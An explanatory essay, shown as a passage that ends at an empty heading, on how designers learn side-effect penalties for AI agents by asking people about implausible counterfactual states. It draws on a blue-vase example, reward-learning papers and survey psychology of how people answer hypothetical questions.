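# Human judgments about implausible counterfactual states in learning side-effect penalties

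## Why would anyone ask about a state that cannot occur?

In research on artificial intelligence, a side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not call for. An agent that pursues a goal nearly always causes some. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) retell two cases involving robot vacuum cleaners in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. One in Florida drove over animal faeces and kept cleaning, which spread the mess around the house. Another, in South Korea, caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. Both machines were removing dirt, the only task their designers had given them.

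Much of this research uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to outcomes. An agent rewarded only for reaching a door has no reason to walk around fragile objects on the way. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) attribute this problem to the designer having to specify both what the agent should do and everything it should not do, a list with no natural end. A common remedy is a side-effect penalty, an amount subtracted from the agent's reward when it makes changes that people presumably mind.

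Some penalties need no human input. They measure how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, such as the world in which it did nothing, and penalize it for the distance. *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, calls such formulas "syntactic" and gives two cases to show what they leave out. In the first, a sushi roll is on a conveyor belt and a diner is about to eat it, so the agent should leave it alone. In the second, a vase on a conveyor belt is about to fall off. The agent should lift the vase off and not put it back, even though putting it back would return the room to the baseline. The cases differ in what people care about, which an agent can learn by asking but not by measuring distance from a baseline.

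### A blue vase with a white inside

Suppose a robot carries boxes across a room, and a vase stands on its shortest path. The vase has blue glaze on the outside and white clay inside, so the white shows only if the robot knocks it over and breaks it.

The designer describes each state of the room, meaning a complete arrangement of the things in it at one moment, by features. A feature is one describable property of a state. Two of them matter here: b, which is 1 if the vase is broken and 0 if it is intact, and c, which is 1 if white shows and 0 if it does not. The penalty is a weighted sum:

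P = w_b·b + w_c·c

Here w_b is the penalty for breakage and w_c the penalty for white showing. Suppose the owner minds a broken vase but does not care what colour she sees, with true weights w_b = 10 and w_c = 0. Colour is then a spurious feature, meaning one that people do not mind but that changes together with one they do.

The learner starts without these numbers. It can only present states to the owner and record how strongly she objects, and two features allow four states:

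| The vase | b | c | Penalty | Can this vase get there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, blue | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Broken, white showing | 1 | 1 | w_b + w_c | Yes |
| Intact, white | 0 | 1 | w_c | No |
| Broken, blue all over | 1 | 0 | w_b | No |

In every state this vase can reach, b = c, so the penalty equals (w_b + w_c)·b. Ordinary feedback therefore fixes the sum of the weights at 10 but not how that sum is split between them. The pairs (10, 0), (5, 5), (0, 10) and even (15, −5) fit every answer the owner could give about these states. Feedback on more smashed vases of the same make would only produce the same equation again.

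A designer can resolve this by asking whether the owner would object to the third row, this vase intact but white. Researchers can call this a counterfactual state query, meaning a question about whether a person would object to a described or depicted state that has not occurred. It is also a contrastive query, since the intact white vase and the intact blue one differ in a single feature. If the owner has no objection, w_c is 0, and subtraction gives w_b = 10. Asking about the fourth row would also work, because it gives w_b directly. A designer who asks about both rows can check the answers against each other, since they should add up to the owner's objection to the real broken vase.

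The question about a vase that cannot exist matters because the answer affects how the robot treats other vases. Suppose the robot moves to a second house, where the vase is blue glass all the way through. Breaking it produces b = 1 and c = 0, so the penalty is w_b alone. A learner that had settled on (0, 10) now gives breakage no penalty, and the robot smashes the vase to save a second. The (5, 5) learner's error is less obvious. If the shortcut is worth 6, the robot walks around the vase in the first house, where the penalty is 10, but smashes it in the second, where the penalty is 5. The designer could not have foreseen this from the robot's behavior in the first house. The same learner also penalizes harmless actions, giving a penalty of 5 for lifting a white porcelain vase out of a blue wrapping.

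An even split is the likely outcome. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting each weight to reduce the error, moves two weights by identical amounts when their features always have identical values. If both weights start at zero, they finish at (5, 5). Designers who set the weights by hand can also produce an even split. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) describes agents that learn to control chosen variables and are penalised for disturbing the rest. The designers scale each weight to the range of its variable, so that no variable can contribute more to the penalty than any other. This is a sensible default for someone who has no evidence about what people mind, but it would penalise changing the vase's colour as much as breaking it.

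The shortage grows with the number of features that always change together. If there are n of them, feedback still determines only the sum of their penalties, and the designer needs n − 1 more answers, each about a combination of features that no mixture of the earlier ones could reproduce. Some of those combinations may exist elsewhere in the world, and a designer who can find a blue glass vase should ask about that. If nobody can find one, or nobody knows where the robot will go next, the designer has to use a description or a synthetic picture.

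The subtraction assumes that the penalty is a plain sum, which may be wrong. Perhaps the owner minds white only in shards, because white splinters are hard to see on her pale carpet, where her children play. The correct penalty then needs a third term, w_bc·b·c, for the combination. When she truthfully says that an intact white vase is fine, the learner attributes the whole 10 to breakage, although part of it belongs to the combination. It will then overestimate the penalty for broken blue glass, which is at least a cautious mistake. The form of the answer also matters, because a plain "no" brings w_c down to about zero, whereas a plain "yes" shows only that w_c is positive, not how large it is.

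### Batteries, laptops and hotels

The vase is a made-up example, but researchers have run into the same problem in experiments. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) introduces a method that infers preferences from the state in which a robot finds a room. If someone has been moving about in the room and the vases are still intact, that person presumably took care not to break them. The reward is a weighted sum of features, like the vase penalty. One of the simulated worlds contains a battery-powered toy train that stops after ten time steps unless it gets a new battery. Alice, the simulated resident, started with two batteries. When the robot arrives, one is left and the train is running. The inferred reward favours a working train but also penalises batteries, because Alice would have left the room in nearly the same state whether she wanted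 the train to run or disliked batteries.

The robot still performed well. It took the remaining battery to the train, which serves the real preference and the spurious one equally. As in the first house, the split does no harm as long as the two features change together. In a world with a dustbin, though, a robot with that reward would have some reason to throw batteries away.

Watching people reveals little about outcomes they never had occasion to avoid, which is one reason to ask them. Shah and colleagues also report a case where this limits their method. In one room, the vase stands far from any route Alice would have taken but on the robot's route. Her behaviour gives no evidence about whether she minds the vase breaking, so the method gives breakage a weight near zero and the robot breaks the vase.

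A robot can also fail because its list of features omits the one people care about, and this failure can look the same from outside. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), people showed a robot how to keep its distance from their bodies, but it learned to keep its distance from a laptop because its features included the laptop and not the person. Asking about an implausible state cannot fix this, because the learner has no feature to represent the answer. The white-vase query works only because breakage and colour are both on the list.

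The usual tests do not catch the problem either. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports three benchmark tasks on which learned rewards scored well on test data but led to poor behaviour once an agent optimised them, even with large amounts of preference data. This is what the vase algebra would lead us to expect, because test data from the first house contain only vases with b = c, and every split scores perfectly on those.

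*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports this pattern in small language-model agents that learn to ask for confirmation before using certain tools. Agents trained without notes on the tools' effects tied the habit to the tools' names, and lost much of it when they met tools with new names. They used the name as a proxy for the effect, just as a learner might use white as a proxy for breakage. One remedy was to write the effects into the tool descriptions so that agents could use them to decide when to ask.

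The fullest modern treatment concerns preference optimization, in which developers train a language model on pairs of responses, one of them marked as better. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about an ICML 2026 paper, describes a small language model trained to choose the better of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better, but in training, trivia such as street numbers and lobby sizes had a correlation of 0.99 with the right answer. The trained model chose correctly 92% of the time while the correlation held and 64% of the time when the experimenters reversed it. In a companion experiment on a small neural network, accuracy under reversal stayed at about 25% whether the training set had 2,000 pairs or 128,000.

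This goes further than the vase example, where b and c always agree, so the data cannot separate them. A correlation of 0.99 leaves some evidence for telling features apart, but the learner still put weight on the trivia. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. Spurious differences may predict the preferred response directly, or they may predict it because they correlate with differences in the features that matter. Both are properties of the distribution that the pairs come from, so collecting more pairs from it changes neither.

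Both works correct this by training on ties, which are pairs of options that match in everything that matters, differ in something that doesn't, and have a winner marked at random. An intact blue vase and an intact white one form such a pair. Adding ties whose irrelevant features differed strongly, equal to 30% of the training set, raised the hotel model's accuracy under reversal from 64% to 87% and left its ordinary accuracy at 92%. Moya and colleagues also work out which ties are most useful. A tie shifts the weights in proportion to tanh(m/2), where m is the current gap between the values the model assigns to the two options, so a model that already values them equally learns nothing from it. By the same reasoning, a designer gains most from asking about white vases when the learner has put a lot of weight on white.

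This subject involves people because it differs from the hotel experiment in one way. In that experiment, the researchers wrote the rule for what makes a hotel good, so they knew that street numbers were irrelevant. A designer of side-effect penalties does not know whether the owner minds white and has to find out from her, because only she can say whether the pair is a tie. According to the post on tie training, deciding which of two near-equals is better is "exactly the sort of judgment that spurious features are likely to corrupt".

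### Asking people about features one at a time

The idea of asking people such questions predates this recent work. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a simulated robot that must cross an office to turn off a switch. The quickest path dirties a carpet, while others require the robot to open a door or move boxes that may hold something fragile. The robot sorts features of the office into those it may change, those it must not change, and those whose status is unknown, and it treats the unknown ones as forbidden unless the user says otherwise. It may ask the user one question, about at most k features. The algorithm first discards every feature that no optimal plan would change, whatever the user's answers. From the rest, it picks the question with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most value the robot could lose by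 asking that question instead of a better one.

Zhang and colleagues assume for most of the paper that permission to change one feature implies nothing about any other. This seems reasonable for boxes and carpets, but it fails for the vase. If we ask the owner "May the robot change the colour that shows?", the only such change she can picture is a broken vase, so her "no" is really about breakage. Asking about an intact white vase is an attempt to separate colour from breakage.

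In their framework the mix-up does little harm, because a "no" only keeps the robot cautious and each object has its own entry. In the experiments every carpet is a separate feature, and the user's answer about one carpet applies only to that carpet. However, the robot has to ask many questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking fewer when, for instance, all boxes have the same status, so that the robot needs to ask about only one. This idea could easily be extended to a penalty that carries over to objects nobody has asked about, and the split between w_b and w_c would then begin to matter. In their later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), the agent instead asks about as few side effects as possible until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

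In the same year, Krakovna and colleagues called it "unclear how well" an agent can learn to avoid side effects from human oversight. They expected the result to depend on how varied the settings were in which people gave feedback and how well the agent generalized from them. They preferred a penalty that needs no human judgment and rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. In the vase example, a house with one glazed vase provides no variety in the relevant feature, and the counterfactual query is a way to create it.

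*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) is a closer successor. Its robot learns a penalty from several kinds of feedback, including approval, correction, ranking and the direction of the person's gaze, and chooses the kind expected to give the most information for the effort. Here too, the examples include vases. Breaking one on a carpet is mild, with a penalty of 5, and breaking one on a hard floor is severe, with a penalty of 10. A random forest, a collection of decision trees, extends the answers to states nobody has labelled.

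This design does not solve the vase problem, for two reasons. The robot draws its questions from states in its own environment, and if all the vases there have white insides, a decision tree can split on colour as easily as on breakage. Anand and Saisubramanian also assume that any human feedback the robot receives is accurate, and they tested the method in simulation. That simplification is reasonable for a paper about choosing questions, but it does not address Krakovna's doubt. Saisubramanian and colleagues had already written that finding representations people can interpret when an agent queries them was largely an open problem.

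### Unreachable, unfamiliar, unnatural-looking

"Implausible" can mean several things when applied to a state, and the differences affect how far anyone should trust the answer.

A state is unreachable if no sequence of actions and events leads to it from the current state. The intact white vase is unreachable given what the robot can currently do. If the robot had white paint, it could reach that state, and a question about it would be an ordinary question about a possible outcome.

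Whether a state is unfamiliar depends on the person judging it. The intact white vase is unreachable, but it is perfectly familiar to the owner because she has seen white vases in shops. A fleet of robots could stack ten thousand vases to the roof of a warehouse next week, yet she has never seen anything like that. Researchers call a case off-distribution when it is unlike the cases met before, and it helps to specify who met them. The white vase is off-distribution only for the learner.

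A state looks unnatural when something in its depiction is visibly wrong. For example, an image editor may turn the vase white but leave its blue reflection on the tabletop. A poor enough rendering can make any state look unnatural, including one the owner sees every morning.

None of these is a contradiction. A reader's comment on *Models, myths, dreams, and Cheshire cat grins*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of something both falling and stationary, which we cannot imagine because the two ideas make opposite predictions about the same facts. A vase with b = 1 and b = 0 would be a contradiction of this kind, and no query can use it. The white vase is also not an "impossible colour", which is vision scientists' term for a colour, such as reddish green, that the eye does not ordinarily see. White is an everyday colour, but this vase cannot be both white and whole.

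If unreachability were the only problem, the query might be quite safe. A stranger who sees a picture of an intact white vase doesn't know that the clay and glaze rule it out, so she will answer about a white vase. The query is harder for the owner, who knows her vase is blue. Shown it in white, she may well wonder who painted it, or whether someone broke the original and bought a replacement, and object to that. This is an objection to oddness, meaning one caused by the strangeness of the state and not by the feature the query was meant to test. The learner can't record it separately, so it treats her "yes" as evidence of a positive w_c, which is the error the question was supposed to remove.

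## How do people form an answer about a state they have never met?

An owner who is asked about a colour but objects to the repainting is sincere, but has made a mistake somewhere between hearing the question and answering it. Survey researchers have spent decades studying how people get from a question to an answer. They mostly asked about other subjects, so applying their findings to a robot and a vase takes some guesswork.

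### From question to answer

*The Psychology of Survey Response* (Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski, 2000) gives the standard account, which divides answering into comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response. Effortmark's *Book review* lists the smaller steps in each. A person works out what the questioner wants to know and links the key words to familiar things. She then searches her memory and fills in missing details. She combines this material into a judgment, estimating where her memory is incomplete. Finally, she fits the judgment to one of the available answers and may edit her answer, for example to avoid sounding rude.

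An earlier version, by Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive processes underlying context effects in attitude measurement*, starts from the assumption that attitudes are structures in long-term memory. This assumption suits a question about broken vases, since the owner has probably minded a breakage before. But she has no memory of her own vase in white, so she has to answer mostly by filling in missing details. For this kind of query, the steps are closer to understanding the question, imagining the state, evaluating it and reporting the result.

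Few studies have shown that people perform these operations in this order, so the account is more useful as a list of places where an answer can go wrong. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, concluded that the model was still leading to useful research but did not adequately cover people's motivation or the social side of an interview, both of which matter when the question sounds silly.

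### Which vase does she picture?

The owner may replace the state in the question with the nearest one she considers possible. The best evidence that people repair odd situations this way comes from *Norm Theory* (Kahneman and Miller, 1986). According to the theory, an event brings to mind its own standard of comparison, made up of similar memories and alternatives the person constructs on the spot. The event seems abnormal when alternatives to it come to mind easily.

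In one experiment, people read about a man who died in a car crash and completed his family's thought "If only...". In one version he had taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had left work at an unusual time. Of the answers that mentioned route or time, over 80% changed the unusual detail back to the normal one. In another experiment, people saw a list of weightlifters in which the last entry did not fit the trend. Most found the entry surprising, and 86% of those who changed one number changed the effect (the weight lifted) rather than the cause (the athlete's body weight).

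With the vase, breakage is the cause and white clay showing is the effect. If the owner repairs the mismatch as the weightlifting subjects did, she imagines the vase blue again and reports no objection. The learner sets w_c to 0, which happens to be right for her, but an owner who hated white could give the same answer. If she imagines the vase white and broken, she reports an objection of 10. The learner then attributes the whole objection to colour, and the robot smashes the blue glass vase in the second house. The same habit can therefore lead the learner to put too little or too much weight on colour, depending on which feature the owner repairs.

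This is a conjecture for side-effect queries, because the experimenters invited their subjects to change something, whereas a designer wants the owner to leave the state exactly as described.

A person presumably has less reason to replace a state that seems plausible to her. Plausibility in this sense differs from reachability. Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard (2017), in *Counterfactual Plausibility and Comparative Similarity*, drew on the philosopher David Lewis's idea that people judge an imagined alternative by comparing the world in which it is true with the actual one. In seven studies with 6,405 participants, De Brigard, Henne and Stanley (2021), in *Perceived similarity of imagined possible worlds affects judgments of counterfactual plausibility*, found that perceived similarity between the two worlds predicted how plausible the alternative seemed. Goulding and Friedman, in *Possibility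 Judgments May Depend on Assessments of Similarity to Known Events*, used 80 ordinary, unusual and impossible events and found that people's average ratings of whether an event was possible correlated strongly with ratings of whether it resembled events they knew had happened.

This could help the designer. A world in which the potter chose white glaze differs from the owner's world by one small decision, so the owner may accept it easily. A world in which the robot hits the vase and the glaze turns white, but the vase doesn't break, is unlike anything she knows. Both worlds have the same values of b and c, and the robot can't reach either.

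A designer who uses a good picture to make a state easier to imagine may not make it seem more plausible. Morales-Torres, Miceli and De Brigard (2026) report evidence for this in *Plausibility in episodic counterfactual thinking does not depend on the difficulty of the mental simulation*. There is some evidence that people imagine implausible events differently. In a brain-imaging study by Parikh, Ruzic and colleagues (2018), the core of the default network, a group of brain regions involved in remembering and imagining, was more active for alternatives that participants found plausible. That does not show that judgments about implausible events are worse.

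### Who painted it?

Even if the owner does picture an intact white vase, she still knows that hers is blue. *Imaginative Thought* suggests that a reader who understands the sentence "If Abi had pressed the button the machine would have stopped" builds one mental model of the supposition and another of the presumed facts, in which Abi did not press the button and the machine kept going. On this account, the owner has a white vase and a blue vase in mind at once, and she may look for an explanation of the difference.

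People's reactions to an outcome change with its history. Kahneman and Miller asked 92 people about two drivers who had similar accidents, one on his regular route and the other on a route he took only for a change of scenery. Of those asked, 82% thought the second driver would be more upset. If the owner imagines a repainting, that could change the owner's answer in the same way.

The experiment supports only part of this explanation, because its subjects read the history in the text and didn't have to invent it. It is a reasonable guess that owners invent histories for implausible states and then judge those histories.

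### Does strange feel bad?

Strangeness could also affect the evaluation directly, without any story. Kahneman and Miller propose that people react more strongly to an event when its causes are abnormal. In a study by Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland, people recommended compensation for a man who had been shot and severely injured in a robbery. Some read that it happened in the shop he used most often. Others read that he had gone to a different shop because his regular one was closed, and they recommended over $100,000 more for the same injury. Participants did not think he was more likely to be shot in one shop than in the other, so perceived risk does not explain the gap.

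*The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) repeated three of the classic experiments on exceptional and routine behaviour in two pre-registered studies with 684 participants, and again found the effect on regret. Criticism can follow a different pattern from regret. When Kahneman and Miller described two drivers who were robbed by hitchhikers, 88% of people expected more regret from the man who almost never picked up hitchhikers, but 77% expected others to criticize the man who often did. An owner's objection to a robot's action may be closer to criticism than to regret, in which case strangeness could either strengthen or weaken the objection.

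These experiments also concern outcomes that were already bad. An intact white vase is not a bad outcome for this owner, and multiplying an objection of zero still gives zero, so the experiments are not evidence that strangeness alone creates an objection. They apply better to the other impossible state, the broken vase that is blue all over, which is both bad and strange. If she objects to it at 13 when breakage alone deserves 10, the learner overestimates w_b. Asking about both impossible states would reveal the error, because her answers would add up to 13 instead of 10.

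Norm theory raises another difficulty for the subtraction. In an experiment by Paul Slovic, one group gave a 7/36 chance of winning $9 an average rating of 9.4 on a 20-point scale. Another group gave an average of 14.4 to the same bet with an added 29/36 chance of losing 5 cents, although it is strictly worse. Kahneman and Miller argue that people compared the second bet with other bets that can lose money, among which it looks excellent, and the first with bets that cannot, among which it looks mediocre. In the same way, the owner might compare the white vase with other ornaments and the broken one with other accidents. Her two numbers would then be on different scales, and subtracting one from the other would mean little. When people rated both kinds of bet in one series, the paradox tended to disappear.

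### When there is no view to retrieve

Even if the owner pictures the right vase and infers nothing about its past, she may have no opinion about it and have to form one while answering. Researchers call this a constructed preference, as opposed to one retrieved from memory. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) reviews two decades of experiments and concludes that people often construct preferences when options are important, complex or unfamiliar.

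Most of Slovic's evidence concerns preference reversals, in which people reverse their ranking of two options when asked in a different way. He and Sarah Lichtenstein ran a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave players an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other gave them a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Players chose the two about equally often. Yet when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

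Slovic, with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, later tested what causes such reversals. Only 10% came from circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The other 90% violated procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent methods of asking should produce the same ranking. The method of asking made a large difference in a road-safety problem. When people chose between two programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the problem with one figure missing and filled it in so that the programmes were equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

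Slovic explains the road-safety result by proposing that the most important attribute counts for more when people choose than when they match or rate. If breakage is the most important attribute of a vase, a designer who asks "Which of these two is worse?" would learn a larger w_b, relative to w_c, than one who asks people to rate their objection from 0 to 10, even if both describe the facts in the same words. This has not been tested with vases, but Slovic also reports reversals with air quality and computers, where 41% of respondents chose cleaner air but put a higher monetary value on a computer upgrade.

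*Survey questions about party competence* describes a memory model in which a person can construct a preference without a prior opinion, as long as she has some relevant considerations to draw on. An owner asked about a white vase might think of her curtains, of the aunt who gave her the blue one, or of how white shows dust. Her answer depends on what she thinks of and how she weighs it. The paper also cites interviews about civil liberties in which people unfamiliar with the issue gave quick answers, then often changed them after more thought.

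### Saying something anyway

Some people answer without forming an opinion. In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked survey respondents about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. About a third gave an opinion on it. When interviewers offered a "no opinion" option at the outset, the share fell to about one in ten. Other researchers found similar proportions when they asked about real but obscure laws on monetary control and agricultural trade.

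Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, then asked different groups different versions of questions about three fictitious issues, and repeated the experiment. They attribute the opinions people gave largely to pressure to answer, which comes from how the interviewer asks the question and handles "don't know". This pressure affects the final step, reporting, because a respondent can understand that she has no view and still say "yes" when the interviewer seems to want an answer.

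Survey researchers call it satisficing when someone gives an acceptable answer with less effort than a careful one would take. The question about the white vase seems likely to encourage this, because the owner can see that the situation will never arise and has little reason to think hard about it. It is hard to predict whether she would then say "fine" to finish quickly or "leave my vase alone" to be safe.

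The comparison with fictitious laws is imperfect. Bishop's respondents did not know that the act was imaginary, and some may have guessed its purpose from its name and given real opinions about something else. The owner knows that her vase is not white, so she might refuse the question more readily than they did, if the designer gives her that option.

### Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals

Stuart Armstrong's series of forum posts, including *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019), is the most direct attempt to describe such questions for AI alignment. Armstrong starts from the observation that few of a person's preferences are in her mind at any moment. A question brings some of them up by causing her to use a mental model of a situation and make a judgment inside that model. A one-step hypothetical is a brief question about a problem she has not considered before, such as whether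 a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Armstrong wants her first reaction, and he keeps the intervention short so that asking about her values does not change them.

In Armstrong's notation, a mental model contains properties, and a described situation fixes the values of some and leaves the others open. The person then compares two situations. The sign of her judgment shows which she prefers, and its size shows how strongly. This makes it easy to write down what happens when the owner infers that someone repainted her vase. Suppose her model contains a property r, which is 1 if the vase has a new coat of paint, and that she minds this at 5. The question fixes b = 0 and c = 1 but leaves r open. If she fills in r = 1, her objection is

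w_c·1 + w_r·1 = 0 + 5 = 5

A learner with no feature for repainting records w_c = 5 and, by subtraction, w_b = 5, so the respondent's honest answer returns the weights to the even split.

Armstrong predicts that answers to one-step hypotheticals will contradict each other as phrasing and timing change, more than answers to usual questions do. Different phrasings may bring up different mental models, or different judgments within one model. But he does not expect the answers to be "completely random", and he thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative. His example is a person who prices a small violin many times. The prices vary widely around a mean of about 5.5, but the mean alone doesn't show that they differ between morning, midday and evening, or that they change when the seller accurately describes the violin as handmade.

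The violin prices are imaginary, so they illustrate the prediction but don't test it. There is better support for the weaker claim that people's answers change most on subjects they have thought about least. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, another of his posts, makes this claim and cites a 1950 survey of Americans. In the survey, 36% agreed that communist journalists should be free to report from the United States when that question came first, but 73% agreed when it followed a question about American journalists in the Soviet Union. The post describes the values of people who switch as "underdetermined", and acknowledges that others had a firm view all along.

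One reader of the posts asked whether a hypothetical reveals a hidden preference or forces a choice that the person later defends to stay consistent. Armstrong replied that it was a bit of both, and that later rationalization hardly mattered because nobody would actually ask all these questions. That reply does not help a designer who does ask them. If the owner says "yes" on Monday without much thought and repeats it on Friday to be consistent, the designer may mistake the matching answers for a settled view.

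Another reader doubted the notation, noting that a person may prefer an apple to an orange today and the reverse tomorrow. Adding the day as a property removes the contradiction, but the reader worried that such a property would be easy to overlook, and doubted that the mind contains preferences at all. The repainting example supports the worry about overlooked properties, since the whole error came from a property the designer had left out.

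### Asking again

Behind these doubts is a disagreement about what the designer is measuring. Suppose that the owner has a stable objection θ to the white vase and reports it with random noise. Each answer is then

x = θ + e

where e averages zero. If e has a standard deviation of 4, the mean of 16 independent answers has a standard error of 4/√16 = 1, and more questions make it smaller.

Now suppose that the person makes up her preference while answering. Each answer is x = μ_f + e, where μ_f depends on the wording f of the designer's question and e is random error. Sixteen questions about "a white vase" might average 0, and sixteen about "your vase, now white" might average 5. Asking more questions makes each average more precise but doesn't close the gap of 5. The pooled average is 2.5 only because the designer used each wording equally often.

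| What the designer changes | Stable preference with noise | Preference made on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the same question again | Answers scatter around one value | Answers may agree closely if the same considerations come to mind |
| The wording, with the same facts | Same average | The average can move |
| A rating becomes a choice | Same ranking | The ranking can reverse |
| More time to think | Less scatter around the same value | The value itself can move |

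Agreement between repeated answers therefore cannot distinguish the two views, and may even be higher under the second. Rewording the question is a better test but not a decisive one. Slovic quotes a joke in which one baseball umpire calls pitches as he sees them and another says they are nothing until he calls them. The first umpire can be biased as well as noisy, and a person with a stable preference might likewise report it too high whenever the wording is alarming. In that case a designer could in principle correct for the wording and recover the same θ from every version, but if the preference is constructed, there is no such value to recover.

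The owner may also hold both kinds at once. Her objection to breakage is probably stable, and her view of the white vase is probably new. The subtraction in the vase example treats them as equally firm.

Repeating the question can change the answer too. In *Coming to Grips With the Past* (De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter, 2013), people repeatedly imagined alternative versions of past events. According to Stanley and colleagues, the repetition made those alternatives seem less plausible. An owner who repeatedly pictures the white vase may likewise find it harder to believe in. Armstrong thinks a questioner can ask one or two questions before the person's attitude shifts and "further data would become tainted". A commenter asked why the later answers should be the tainted ones, since people usually judge better after more thought. The civil-liberties interviews show that people changed their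 answers but not whether the new answers were better, so they are compatible with either opinion.

Experience can make people more consistent. Slovic reports that economists eventually eliminated preference reversals among bets in simulated markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. An owner can similarly learn which breakages she minds by living with a robot, but she won't find out whether she was wrong about the white vase, because it will never stand on her table.

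## Can people judge synthetic images and simulated behaviour?

The closest the owner can get to a white version of her vase is a picture of one. A program can generate any number of such pictures, as well as short videos of a robot's behaviour. An early attempt to have people judge generated images failed.

In 1992, Kevin Lang and Eric Baum reported on a program that was learning to recognize handwritten digits by generating its own images and asking people which digit each one showed. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) explains that the attempt failed because people could not answer reliably. A typical image was a blur about halfway between a 5 and a 7, and people labelled such blurs very inconsistently.

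### Why the program asked about blurs

The blurs resulted from how the program chose its questions. Baum and Lang had described the method earlier in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*. It treats each image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, and starts with two examples from different categories, such as a 5 and a 7. The right answer changes from "5" to "7" somewhere on the straight line between them. The program presents the midpoint for classification. If the answer is "5", the change must lie in the half nearer the 7, so the program presents the midpoint of that half next, and so on. Ten questions narrow the location to 1/1,024 of the original distance. The program then searches for more boundary points close to the first until it has as many points as there are pixels, which is enough to determine a flat boundary.

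In Baum and Lang's own tests, a computed function supplied the answers. The method learned functions to 99% accuracy in an hour and a half, while the standard training method accounted for only 90% of the training data after 150 hours.

A function has an exact answer at every midpoint, however odd the image looks, but people do not. Each answer also moves the next question closer to the boundary, where people find the images hardest to judge. Angluin and colleagues cite psychological research in which people were typically inconsistent about exactly where the boundary between categories lies.

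A single wrong answer also causes an error that later answers can't fully correct. Suppose the digit changes 0.6 of the way from the 5 to the 7, and someone calls the first midpoint, at 0.5, a "7". Every later question then falls in the first half of the line. Correct answers there move the estimate back up towards 0.5, but no further, so an error of at least 0.1 remains however many questions follow. An error of this size matters because the other boundary points are close by. If two points are 0.1 apart and one of them is off by 0.1, the line through them can tilt by 45 degrees.

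A designer could run into the same trouble with side effects. The obvious way to find out how pale a vase must be before its owner minds is to show her a dark blue one and a white one, then the shade between them, and keep halving the range. This leads to the shade she is least sure about.

Angluin and colleagues went on to study formal models of missing and wrong answers. They also said that if a person cannot classify a blur, it does not matter how the learner classifies it. That is reasonable for digits, since a machine does not need to read blurs, but it does not apply to the vase, because the designer wants to use the answer about the white vase to work out the penalty for breaking other vases.

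### Half bird, half cat

The account of the digit experiment gives no figures, but *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (Collins, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) gives some for a similar kind of image. Mixup trains image classifiers on blends of two photographs. If every pixel is weighted 75% from a horse photograph and 25% from a ship photograph, the blend is labelled 75% horse and 25% ship. Collins and colleagues recruited 159 people to test whether they would label the blends the same way.

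These blends are unfamiliar and look unnatural, so they are harder to judge than a good picture of a white vase. The photographs were also small and coarse, and some were hard to make out even before blending.

In the largest experiment, 81 people judged 2,070 blends. Collins and colleagues told them which two categories each blend contained, and asked for the proportions and a confidence rating. The median judgement was about right for blends that were half and half. For other proportions, the judgements followed an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, which fits earlier research on how people perceive categories.

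Judgments of individual images could be far from the actual blend. People judged one equal blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird on average, and one equal blend of a car and a bird to be 87% car. Errors like these can cancel out over thousands of images, but not when a designer shows only a single picture of a vase.

People had some idea of when they were on weak ground. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average confidence was 0.79 for blends dominated by one photograph (90% to 10%) and 0.63 for equal blends. This turned out to be useful in training. Collins and colleagues trained classifiers on the blends with different labels and measured how far their predictions were from human judgements of ordinary photographs, so that lower scores are better:

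| Labels for the blended images | Score |
|---|---|
| The true proportions | 1.65 |
| People's average estimates | 1.78 |
| People's average estimates, softened where confidence was low | 1.48 |

The classifier therefore did worse with human labels alone than with labels set by simple arithmetic, but better when the human labels came with confidence ratings. A learner that records what the owner says about a white vase but not how sure she is may be discarding the more useful part of her answer.

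#### Seeing something else entirely

In a small follow-up, eight people labelled 100 blends without being told which categories were in them. They often saw categories that were not in the blend, and placed 38.3% of their probability on such categories. Part of this figure may come from the scoring, because Collins and colleagues spread some probability over every category that a participant had not ruled out.

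A designer who shows the owner a picture without a caption takes the same risk. If the owner sees the white object as a jug, or as a plaster model of her vase, her answer will be about the jug or the model. A caption would probably help, but the experiments do not test this directly, because the people who knew the categories also had a different task.

#### Steady answers and flipped answers

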